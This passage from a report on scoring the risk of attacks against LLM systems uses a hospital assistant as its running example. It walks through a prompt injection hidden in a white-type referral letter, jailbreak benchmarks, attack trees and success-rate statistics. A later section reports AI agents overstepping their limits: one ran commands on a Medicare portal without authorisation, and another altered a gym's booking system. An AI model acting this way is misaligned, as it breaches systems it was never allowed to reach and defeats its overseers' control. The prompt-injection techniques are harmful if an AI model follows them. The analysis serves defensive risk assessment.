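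A product between 18 and 36 can be rated either medium or high, because two medium averages can have a product from 9 to almost 36, while a medium and a high average can have a product as low as 18. Moia and colleagues point to a larger reversal in their own results, where a threat with a product of 24.4 is rated high and one with 33.1 is rated medium.

Neither order is obviously right. CVSS happens to give the same order as the matrix, partly because A01 needs a user to act and A03 doesn't. But raising A01's integrity rating by one step would make its impact high and give it the same label as A03. A gap of one product point or one label is too small to justify spending money on A03 first.

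Averaging can also hide a severe loss of one kind. Moia and colleagues give three of their confidentiality threats the maximum score of 9 for loss of confidentiality, 0 for integrity and availability, and 1 for accountability. The technical impact of each is therefore (9 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.5, or low. All three get a low overall OWASP rating, although their CVSS score is 5.3, or medium. A hospital may worry most about leaked records, so the OWASP average is a poor fit for it unless the assessor gives confidentiality extra weight, which the method allows.

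Where the labels differed, OWASP's was usually higher. Six threats were critical under OWASP and none under CVSS, so a hospital that planned to fix every critical threat would have nothing to fix if it used CVSS.

### Whether CVSS can tell attacks apart

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether the scales distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning. Three language models scored each attack with DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating, CVSS 3.1 and SSVC, a decision tree that produces an instruction such as "scheduled" or "immediate" instead of a number. The two researchers questioned the models' reasoning and combined the results.

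For the numerical scales, they calculated each factor's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, they used entropy, which is zero if every attack gets the same category and rises as attacks spread more evenly across the categories. They concluded that scores varied little from attack to attack, especially on factors with a fixed set of values such as those in CVSS.

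For example, all sixteen jailbreaks they rated have a network attack vector, a low impact on confidentiality and no impact on availability, so three of the eight CVSS choices don't distinguish between them. In the ratings that Moia and colleagues made themselves, nine integrity threats have identical CVSS choices and a score of 7.6. They remark that most of the ties in their results involve jailbreaks.

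It is less clear how much this counts against CVSS. Some attacks may really be about equally severe. Averaging three raters' scores and rounding the result also reduces differences, because it pulls unusual ratings towards the middle. And the scores are for techniques from research papers, so they can't reflect how the harm from a jailbreak varies with the tools and data a particular model can access.

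Some of the ratings are also unreliable. Four of the jailbreaks have the same CVSS string, but three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1, even though the CVSS formula gives identical strings the same score. To check the models they used as raters, the researchers had them score nine known software flaws. The models matched the official CVSS choices on seven of the nine but the full set of SSVC choices on only one. The official ratings are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The finding is plausible, and its overlap with Moia and colleagues' work supports it, but the exact amount of variation deserves little confidence.

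SkillVetBench offers a more recent comparison, using CVSS 4.0. Hossain and colleagues studied skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and tools that people share for agents to install. They had a language model read each skill's files without running them, choose the CVSS metrics, and give five further ratings from 0 to 3. These ratings cover how easily text can redirect the skill (IFR), how sensitive its data is (DG), how hard its actions are to undo (AI), how far harm could spread (BR) and how much more dangerous the skill becomes alongside others (CA). The researchers combine them into a score called SARS:

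SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. On a set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, the mean CVSS score was 1.84 for data exposure and 3.57 for prompt injection, both in the low band. Hossain and colleagues attribute the low scores to CVSS having no metric for how easily a prompt can hijack a skill or for how skills combine, so harm that exists only in written instructions can score low.

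They publish the mean ratings for each category, and applying their formula to those gives the last column:

| Category | Mean CVSS 4.0 | Mean SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.65 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.34 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.20 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.67 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.19 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.09 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.11 |
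| No issue | 0.00 | 1.67 |

CVSS and SARS rank the categories in almost the same order, with only supply chain and data exposure swapping places, by 0.02 of a point. SARS spreads the seven harmful categories over a narrower range than CVSS does, so it isn't better at telling one kind of harmful skill from another. Its advantage is the wider gap between harmful and harmless skills. On these averages, a team that acts only on medium scores and above would ignore data exposure under CVSS but deal with it under SARS.

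The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters, because the same model produced both sets of ratings. CVSS scores aren't always low. A skill called windows-control, which operates a computer's mouse and keyboard, got the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 but 8.0 on SARS. The judge model had marked the skill as a weakness that attackers were already exploiting, although reading a skill's files can't establish that.

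### OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring project

OWASP developed AIVSS in response to the complaint that CVSS misses what is distinctive about AI systems. AIVSS is for agents, which OWASP defines as systems that set and pursue goals, plan, use external tools and draw on memory. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the current version in mid-2026, according to the security vendor Spektion.

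An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, then uses a rubric to assess ten amplification factors, which are features of an agent that can make an ordinary weakness more dangerous. These factors produce an agentic risk score. A threat multiplier and a mitigation factor adjust the result, so the final severity depends on what the agent can do in its environment and on the defences around it.

For the letter, this improves on a bare CVSS base score. The hospital could factor in the assistant's freedom to send messages, and could lower the score after requiring staff to approve each one. That answers the objection that CVSS has nowhere to record an agent's powers, at least for systems that meet OWASP's definition. The hospital assistant is a borderline case because it uses tools but only pursues the goals that staff give it. A plain chatbot that reveals its training data is out of scope.

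Relying on CVSS is also difficult when an attack has no published score. Spektion describes the starting point as the CVSS score of a published CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. A hidden instruction in a letter to one hospital has no such entry, so the hospital must choose the CVSS metrics itself, including the ones that are hard to apply to prompt injection. If that base score is too low, the amplification factors have to raise the final score to compensate.

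OWASP also ranks the ten core AIVSS risks by severity, based on expert assessment. Tool misuse is first, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions is last. In OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, prompt injection is first. The letter manipulates the assistant's instructions to misuse a tool, so it could be placed first or last in the AIVSS list. OWASP says the overlap between its entries is intentional, but assessors who score by category could give the same letter very different priorities depending on the category they choose.

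### Objections to the scores, and the case for using them

All of these methods do arithmetic on ordinal numbers, which give the order of ratings but not the distance between them. A damage rating of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Averaging such numbers can produce a ranking that depends entirely on the numbers chosen for low, medium and high. Suppose attack X is low on one factor and high on another, and attack Y is medium on both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, both attacks average 2. If they count as 1, 2 and 9, X averages 5 and Y averages 2. If they count as 1, 8 and 9, X averages 5 and Y averages 8. All three sets of numbers keep low, medium and high in order, so the ratings give no reason to prefer one result.

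CVSS replaces verbal ratings with numerical weights, but the spacing between them is only a convention. A high loss of confidentiality weighs about two and a half times as much as a low one, whether the data is a clinic's phone list or its psychiatric notes. AIVSS ratings have the same problem, despite a caveat about ordinal and interval scales in the version 0.8 document.

Raters also disagree, sometimes about what a factor means. Pankajakshan and colleagues take OWASP's awareness factor to mean how well attackers know about a weakness, while Mansour Bahar and Wazan take it to mean how aware the defenders are. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also give a higher skill level score to attacks that need more expertise. They give 4 to DAN, a role-play jailbreak, and 7 to GCG, which requires access to a model's internal calculations. Since a higher score raises the estimated likelihood, the harder attack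 appears more likely on this factor.

Judgements differ even with an agreed definition. The three models in that study rated the damage from one jailbreak at 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. Hossain and colleagues found that the mean SARS score for the same labelled set of skills ranged from 1.74 to 5.57, depending on which of four models rated them. Moia and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores reflect their interpretations and should serve as references, not exact measurements. A detailed rubric may reduce the disagreement, but raters can also disagree about each factor it adds.

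A more serious mistake is to treat severity as risk. The CVSS base score does not measure whether anyone wants the hospital's records, how many hostile letters arrive in a year, or what a leak would cost. Two hospitals with the same software and settings would have the same base score even if criminals targeted one every month and never approached the other. OWASP is closer to a measure of risk because it covers motive and business impact, but its likelihood is still a rating rather than a probability. Multiplying 6.6 by a sum of money would produce a figure in pounds with no defensible meaning.

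The argument for using the scores anyway is that a team with fifty rows in its register needs some way to decide where to start. Hossain and colleagues present SARS mainly as a way to rank and sort skills for review, and report that equal weights would change the score of their average memory-poisoning skill only from 6.65 to 6.59. They keep CVSS alongside it because security teams already use CVSS in their repair tickets and deadlines. The two columns in their results also have a similar order, which suggests that a rough ranking can stay much the same when the formula changes, as long as the rater doesn't.

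This defence works for large differences. If the same assessors score one scenario 9 and another 2, and record their ratings and reasons, the first probably deserves attention sooner. The defence doesn't justify ranking 33.1 above 32.1, comparing scores from different teams, or adopting a rule to release any system that scores below 7. Under both DREAD and CVSS, changing a single rating could move the letter's score across that threshold.

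The separate ratings are therefore more useful to the hospital than the total. If it keeps the full CVSS string and the reason for each choice, a colleague can see that the dispute between 6.5 and 7.4 is about whether the records system counts as a separate component. The hospital can settle that by checking how the two systems connect, then apply the same answer to every other row that involves patient records.

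## Scoring whole attack paths through a deployment

CVSS scores one weakness at a time, but the white-type letter succeeds only if it reaches the document store, the search then selects it, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the messaging tool accepts the address. An attack path is a sequence like this, from an entry point to a harm. The hospital could use a score for the whole path to find which step holds the attacker back and where another defence would be wasted.

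Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi scored whole attack paths through a hospital assistant in three linked papers. They mapped the system, then built attack trees, and then calculated CVSS scores with and without defences. They didn't attack a working system, so their figures come from judgement or from published scores for flaws in other software.

### Mapping the assistant

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, which parts process it and where it is stored. The diagram has five entities (people and outside systems), seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three flows between them.

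The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application passes each question to an orchestrator, the software that plans and runs the steps needed to answer it. The orchestrator fetches the patient's data from the hospital's records platform and calls outside services, such as a translator and a medical knowledge base. It then sends a structured prompt to the language model, and the two may exchange several messages before the user sees a reply.

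Eight trust boundaries divide the diagram into zones, such as the users, the records platform, the orchestrator and the outside services. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat data that crosses a boundary as suspect. They generally leave components inside a boundary out of the analysis, assuming they can trust one another, so where a boundary is drawn affects what the assessors check. If the hospital files referral letters in its records platform, the white-type letter ends up in a trusted zone although a stranger wrote it. The assessors would also need to mark the point where letters arrive as a boundary crossing.

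For each element of the diagram, they look for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE:

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or component | An attacker logs in with a clinician's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data or instructions without permission | Hidden text in a knowledge base changes the model's advice |
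| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can then prove | An insider deletes the log of a malicious prompt |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | An eavesdropper reads a patient's symptoms in transit |
| Denial of service | Stopping legitimate users from using the system | A flood of complex queries delays answers to doctors |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond those granted | Weak access controls let an outsider alter the model |

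The threats that apply depend on the type of element. A process can face all six, while an entity faces only spoofing and repudiation. The language model counts as a process here because this hospital runs a downloaded model on its own servers. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that a model rented over the internet would be an entity, with impersonation and lack of accountability as its main threats.

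The hospital in the white-type letter example rents its model. Under this scheme, its assessors would stop checking the model for tampering, although the letter works just as well on a rented model. They could still catch the problem when checking the data flows for tampering. The original diagram shows prompt injection both at the model and in the flow from the user to the web application.

### Attack trees for three goals

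An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps and alternatives that lead to it. An attack-defence tree also attaches defences to the steps they make harder. The attacker must complete any one branch below an OR node, every branch below an AND node, and every branch in order below a sequence node.

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew separate attack trees for altering care, leaking records and blocking access to records. The tree for altering care has five main branches: prompt injection, badly managed sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of the web session. Most paths have two stages. In the precondition stage, the attacker obtains what the attack requires, such as a stolen login, and in the execution stage, the attacker carries it out.

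The trees show which steps are common to different attack paths. Weak authentication helps an attacker pursue all three goals, so fixing it can affect many paths. Prompt injection also appears in all three trees, including the one for blocking access, because an injected instruction can send the assistant into an endless loop.

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) first scored the trees by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, without using CVSS. They worked through this scoring in detail only for the goal of altering care. A likelihood of 4 means that known techniques exist and moderate defences are in place. An impact of 5 means life-threatening harm or a system-wide failure.

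| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Several paths can lead to the same risk, so the risk's likelihood score came from the most plausible one. For misdiagnosis, this was direct prompt injection, which needs no clinical knowledge and only ordinary access. Tampering with the model scored 2 or 3 because it requires access to the model's files or training process. If the hospital made injection harder, another path could become the most plausible and the score would change.

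The likelihood ratings depend on how much clinical knowledge and technical skill an attack requires, so they are closer to exploitability than to likelihood. The impact ratings are also debatable. A doctor might say that a corrupted dose of a heart drug can kill and deserves a 5, which would give it the same score as misdiagnosis, 20. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave checking the ratings with clinicians and security practitioners to future work.

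Unauthorised procedures are rated 3 as a compromise, because the attack usually needs both a prompt injection, rated 4, and a manipulated orchestrator, rated 2 or 3. The CVSS version replaces such compromises with fixed rules.

### The rules for a path score

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, give each step only the exploitability part of a CVSS 3.1 score:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

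The four factors are attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction, with the standard CVSS weights for an unchanged scope. An attack over the network with low complexity, no account and no help from a user gets the highest possible value:

E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

To choose the factors for a step, they find a comparable flaw in the public CVE catalogue and reuse its published ratings. If several flaws fit, they take the one that is easiest to exploit. They then combine the steps as follows:

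- At an OR node, E is the maximum of the branches, because an attacker can choose the easiest.
- At an AND node, E is the minimum, because the hardest requirement holds the attacker back.
- Along a sequence, E is also the minimum: E(path) = min(E(preconditions), E(execution)).

The execution step keeps its borrowed ratings for attack vector, privileges and user interaction, but its attack complexity is low if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and high otherwise. The reasoning is that an attacker who got in through a rare or fragile opening will also find the next step harder.

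Impact comes in once, at the goal, and follows the usual CVSS formula for an unchanged scope:

base score = impact + E(path), rounded up to one decimal place

Adding impact only at the end of an attack path prevents double counting. Hijacking a session is equally difficult whether it leads to altered care or to a leak, so the assessor can reuse that step and change only the impact.

### The prompt-injection path

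To alter care through prompt injection, the attacker must first gain control over what reaches the model. The tree offers five routes:

| Route | Attack complexity | E |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a user's login | Low | 2.84 |
| Take over a user's computer | Low | 3.89 |
| Be an authorised user with bad intentions | Low | 2.84 |
| Steal a key to the application's interface | Low | 2.07 |
| Intercept the web session | High | 2.22 |

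These are alternatives, so the preconditions get the maximum:

E(preconditions) = max(2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07, 2.22) = 3.89

Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection does too. The attacker can inject the prompt directly or through an outside source such as the knowledge base, and both score 3.89. The rest is short:

E(path) = min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

base score = 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5

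The weight of 0.56 is for a high loss of integrity. A score of 7.5 is high on the CVSS scale.

### What four sets of defences do to the score

A defence in this method changes one or more of the four factors. Requiring a stronger login, for example, raises the privileges that an attacker needs. Nagaraja and Bahsi recalculated the injection path for four combinations:

| Defences | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Base score |
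|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| One precondition hardened | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| All five preconditions hardened | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Guardrails on the injection only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| All five hardened, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The hospital hardens one precondition by tying each session to a known device. This lowers the score for taking over a user's computer from 3.89 to 1.62. But an attacker can still steal a login or misuse a legitimate one, and both routes still score 2.84. The maximum is the score of the easiest remaining route, so most of the reduction doesn't show up in the result.

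Hardening all five routes removes the easy alternatives. Multi-factor authentication and short-lived sessions lower the stolen login to 0.71, and tighter permissions lower the malicious user to 1.23. Restricting what each key can do lowers the key-based route to 0.90, and stronger encryption checks lower interception to 1.62, now the highest of the five. Three of the five routes now have high complexity, so the majority rule also lowers the injection step to 2.22, although that step has no added defence.

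Guardrails make the injection itself harder. The hospital could convert incoming text to a standard form, keep instructions and data in separate fields, and add rules against attempts to override the system prompt. These measures raise the attack complexity, which lowers the injection's score to 2.22. The injection is now harder than getting in, so its score becomes the score for the whole path.

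In the last combination, a member of staff must also approve high-impact actions, which lowers the injection's score from 2.22 to 1.62. The path's score stays at 1.62 because the preconditions had already limited it to that level. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this a strength of the method, since it helps an organisation avoid paying twice for the same reduction. They still see a case for approval as a final safeguard.

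They also give each control a cost level from 1 to 4, based on factors such as engineering effort and disruption to users. The levels rank individual controls but don't add up to the cost level of a package of controls. Hardening one precondition is rated 3, while hardening all five is rated 2–3, even though the larger package includes the same device control.

### A route missing from the tree

None of the five routes describes the white-type letter. Its sender doesn't steal a login, take over a computer or intercept anything, and isn't an authorised user. The tree includes injection through outside sources, but places it after the preconditions, as if the attacker always had to break in first. The hospital could therefore harden all five routes, record a score of 5.3, and still receive the letter.

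The hospital can add a sixth route, in which an outsider gets a document into the store. With the CVSS ratings used earlier for the letter, its exploitability is 2.84. None of the five hardening measures affects it, so the preconditions now score 2.84 after treatment instead of 1.62. Three routes have high complexity and three have low. A tie counts as high, which keeps the injection at 2.22:

E(path) = min(2.84, 2.22) = 2.22, for a base score of 5.9

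Human approval now lowers the injection's score to 1.62 and the base score to 5.3. The finding that approval adds nothing therefore holds only if the letter is left out. A hospital whose policy is that no patient data leaves without a staff member's approval might otherwise have used the table to justify dropping the one control that policy requires.

### Ties and majorities

Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative. A conservative rule in risk assessment normally leans towards the more dangerous answer, but this one counts ties as high complexity, which lowers the score because complex attacks are harder to carry out. If ties counted as low complexity instead, the injection in the six-route example would score 3.89, and the path would score 2.84 with a base score of 6.5.

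The paper's illustration has the same problem. It starts with two alternative preconditions, both of low complexity, and an injection that requires an ordinary account, which gives E = 2.84. The defender then hardens one precondition. This creates a tie, which raises the injection's complexity to high and lowers its score to 1.62. But the other precondition is as easy as before, and an attacker who uses it faces the same injection.

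Reversing the tie rule would help only with even splits. The majority rule would still let routes the attacker never takes affect the difficulty of the next step, even though taking the maximum at an OR node assumes that the attacker chooses the easiest route. An assessor could avoid this by scoring each route together with its own injection step and then taking the maximum over the complete paths.

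### Thirteen paths with the same score

Thirteen of the fifteen scored branches across the three trees are rated 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5.

The agreement comes largely from how the method is set up. Exploitability can't exceed 3.89, and every goal has one high impact and no others, which fixes impact at 3.60. The highest possible score is therefore 7.5, and most undefended paths reach it. The three goals also count as equally severe, because a fatal misdiagnosis, a leaked record and an outage each add 3.60. The earlier 1-to-5 ratings could at least separate a catastrophe from a moderate harm.

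Mansour Bahar and Wazan had found that CVSS scores varied little between individual attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi argued that scoring whole paths would make CVSS scores distinguish between attacks, but on undefended paths it mostly didn't. The thirteen results are also not independent, because all three trees take their score of 3.89 for weak authentication from the same published flaw, and the seven branches for blocking access share one set of preconditions.

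### Long paths and multiple routes

Under these rules, a path with one step at 3.89 scores the same as a path with ten such steps. The probability that an attack succeeds, however, falls as uncertain steps are added. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a one-step attack succeeds 80% of the time and a five-step attack succeeds 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, but taking the minimum would give both the same value.

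The maximum errs in the other direction, by understating the chance of success. If an attacker has five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, at least one works 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. The maximum is still 20%, so closing four of the five routes would appear to achieve nothing. A tree uses both rules, so its final score isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the chance of success.

Multiplying the exploitability scores wouldn't solve this, because they aren't probabilities. Maximum and minimum have an advantage over the averages in DREAD because they depend only on the order of the values, so the spacing between ratings can't change which branch determines the result. The spacing of the CVSS weights still matters within each step, where four of them are multiplied.

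### Borrowed scores

The CVE catalogue lets an assessor score a system before it exists, using ratings that many security teams already know. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that estimates would be vague without such a large source of data. But the borrowed ratings describe access to a flaw in some other product, such as whether the attacker needs an account. They don't measure how often a particular model obeys an injected instruction. Some attacks had no close match in the catalogue, so Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted the ratings of similar flaws. Prompt flooding had no official CVSS 3.1 score, so they derived one.

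As a result, the hospital could replace its model with one that resists injection far better and still have an undefended score of 7.5. The score also doesn't reflect how well a guardrail works. Any guardrail that raises complexity from low to high lowers the injection's score from 3.89 to 2.22, whether it stops 10% of attacks or 99%. Keeping instructions and data in separate fields gives the full reduction at the lowest cost level, and adding filters doesn't lower the score further. The hospital would need test results to choose between guardrails.

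### Whether relative change is enough

Nagaraja and Bahsi anticipate the complaint about identical scores and say they expect similar results because the paths describe undefended systems exposed to a network, with goals chosen for their high impact. In their view, the absolute score matters less than how much it changes when the hospital adds a defence, and the tree shows where to focus effort. Two paths that both score 7.5 may have different causes and need different repairs.

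The tree does supply that information. It separates an injection that begins with a hijacked computer from one that begins with a corrupted orchestrator, and an engineer can act on that difference without a score. The comparison in the first row of treatments is also sensible, because blocking one attack path helps little if an equally easy one stays open. Knowing which steps the paths share is useful for the same reason.

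The relative changes are less reliable than this defence suggests, because they come from the same rules as the absolute scores. In the original tree, hardening all five preconditions scores 1.62 and guardrails alone score 2.22, where lower is better. Adding the missing route, the letter, makes both scores 2.22. If the disputed rule on ties is also changed so that they count as low, hardening scores 2.84 and guardrails stay at 2.22, which reverses the advice.

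Another reason guardrails beat hardening a single precondition is that CVSS lowers its multiplier more for high complexity (from 0.77 to 0.44) than for needing an ordinary account (from 0.85 to 0.62). This weighting may be reasonable for ordinary software, but nobody has shown that it holds for a model receiving hostile text. A hospital could still use the method to compare defences if it redrew the tree for its own system and checked whether the same defence came out best under different scoring rules.

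### When the system exceeds its own authority

Each of the three trees has an attacker's objective at the top. A system can also do something unauthorised when no outsider has interfered with it, as an OpenAI agent did in June 2026 on a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal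 program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The company said its "models took actions we did not intend", in a statement reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

For Services Australia, this was an outside intrusion through a weakness in a website. An ordinary attack tree for the portal could include it, because CVSS does not distinguish between a human intruder and a program. The published accounts describe no stolen login, hostile prompt or altered model at the organisation running the agent. The hospital would be in the same position as that organisation if its own assistant was refused access while looking for a record and found a way around the refusal.

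The early threat model by Nagaraja and Bahsi lists excessive agency among its threats but assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy. The later trees have no branch for an assistant that goes beyond its task unprompted. They include software bugs that misroute tasks, but only in cases where someone has already compromised the orchestrator.

The problem also occurs outside internal test systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discussed an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The directorate, which is responsible for national cyber security, had already warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically meet an objective.

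The hospital could cover this threat with a fourth tree, whose goal would be "the assistant opens or changes something its user has no right to". The preconditions would be a task that the assistant can't finish with its permitted access, a tool that reaches another system, and a weakness or unnecessary permission in that system. Multi-factor authentication would help little because the assistant is already inside. Removing unnecessary permissions and blocking unapproved connections would help more. The CVSS factors fit badly because they measure how much effort an attacker needs. The hospital wants to know how often ordinary tasks lead the assistant to exceed its user's rights.

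The Australian incident can't be used to estimate that frequency. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that at least four intrusions into Australian government sites were known by September. Those runs involved different tasks and safeguards from a hospital's, and the count includes only detected intrusions.

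Detection was also slow. According to Information Age, the agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the agency's security team saw the message the next day. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. Infobae reports that he credited this monitoring with letting OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. The monitoring would not change a path score, because Nagaraja and Bahsi leave alerts, logs and audits out of their exploitability scores. They exclude these measures because they don't make a single attack harder, though they acknowledge that the measures reduce the eventual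 harm.

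## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The path scores don't measure how often the hospital's model would follow the instructions in the white-type letter, so testers have to send it hostile letters. Testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission is called red teaming. The hospital's testers might write twenty letters, run each one ten times through a copy of the assistant filled with dummy records, and count how often a record leaves the system. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks judged to have succeeded.

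Suppose testers try twenty attack letters ten times each. One letter works every time, three work once each, and sixteen never work. Then 13 of the 200 runs succeed (6.5%), four of the twenty letters succeed at least once (20%), and one letter succeeds every time (5%). Researchers use "attack success rate" for all three figures. The rate also depends on which letters, assistant settings, number of attempts and judge the testers choose, and any of these choices can change it more than replacing the model would.

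### The factor that a benchmark supplies

The hospital's earlier made-up estimate was a 40% chance that someone sends a hostile letter this year and a 25% chance that the letter then leads to a disclosure. The second figure combines three separate events, so the full product has four factors:

likelihood of harm = attack attempted × attack reaches the model × model complies × harm is not stopped

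Each factor is the probability of one event, given that the earlier events have happened. With invented values that match the earlier estimate, the product is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.10.

| Factor | Value | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts the attack this year | 0.40 | Mail logs, incidents at similar clinics, judgement about motives |
| The letter reaches the model | 0.90 | Tests of the document store and search |
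| **The model complies** | 0.40 | **Benchmarks and red-team tests of the model** |
| Nothing stops the harm | 0.70 | Tests of the whole deployment, including its filters and staff approval |

A benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing systems, usually measures only the third factor. The testers launch every attack themselves and give it directly to the model, so the first two events are certain. A test of the complete assistant can cover the last three factors together, but the result is still the chance of harm given that this attack reaches this system. If the hospital switched to a model that complied 2% of the time and the other three factors stayed the same, the yearly likelihood would fall to about 0.5%.

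An assessor who uses a success rate measured over fifteen attempts must also change the first factor to the chance that someone tries fifteen times.

### More attempts, higher rates

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, even though the model is equally vulnerable on each attempt.

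Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect behind a published claim that one jailbreak was far better than another. The first jailbreak scored 89%, and GCG, which searches for disruptive strings of characters, scored 31%. But the first jailbreak was counted as successful if any of up to 392 responses to a request succeeded, while GCG had only one response per request. With 392 responses, even a 1% chance per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to the old Llama 2 7B model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response passed the judge. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

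The formula often overstates how much repeated attempts help, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of the hospital's test letters never work and the other half work 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each letter, only 43% of the letters have worked at least once, instead of the 63% the formula gives. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by treating each request's success rate as a separate unknown, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1.

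The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, while the formula predicts 38% and 99%. A likely reason for the large gap at 100 is that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so a single-attempt rate is a poor basis for predicting the result of a long campaign.

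*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a result for N attempts is meaningful only if something varies between them, either the prompt or the target's response. Sending the same prompt a hundred times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt.

The right success rate to measure depends on the attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish between an attacker who can submit many queries, learning from the responses, and one who only controls a document that the system may later read. A dishonest employee could attack the assistant hundreds of times in an evening, while someone who puts an attack in a referral letter gets one try per letter and may learn nothing from a failure.

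What counts as a successful attack should also depend on the harm. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack on a request as successful only if every attempt works, which suits studies of attacks that must work reliably. But one disclosure is enough to harm a patient, so the hospital should count every letter that works at least once.

### What small samples can support

An attack that succeeds in all five trials has an observed success rate of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 100%. The lower limit is about 48% because an attack with that true success rate would succeed five times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). Five trials are therefore too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that works half the time.

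Seeing no successes leaves similar doubt about the true rate. If that rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent trials would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, like the one for five trials, is 3.6%.) The one-sided limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the hospital would need about 3,000 trials without a success to support a claim of less than 0.1%.

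The same arithmetic applies to a result for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model as a browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Ten runs of the same letter share its wording, its hiding place and the task that the nurse sets. If that wording happens to fail, it will probably fail on most of the ten runs, so the later runs add little information about other letters. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect:

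effective sample = total runs ÷ [1 + (runs per letter − 1) × correlation]

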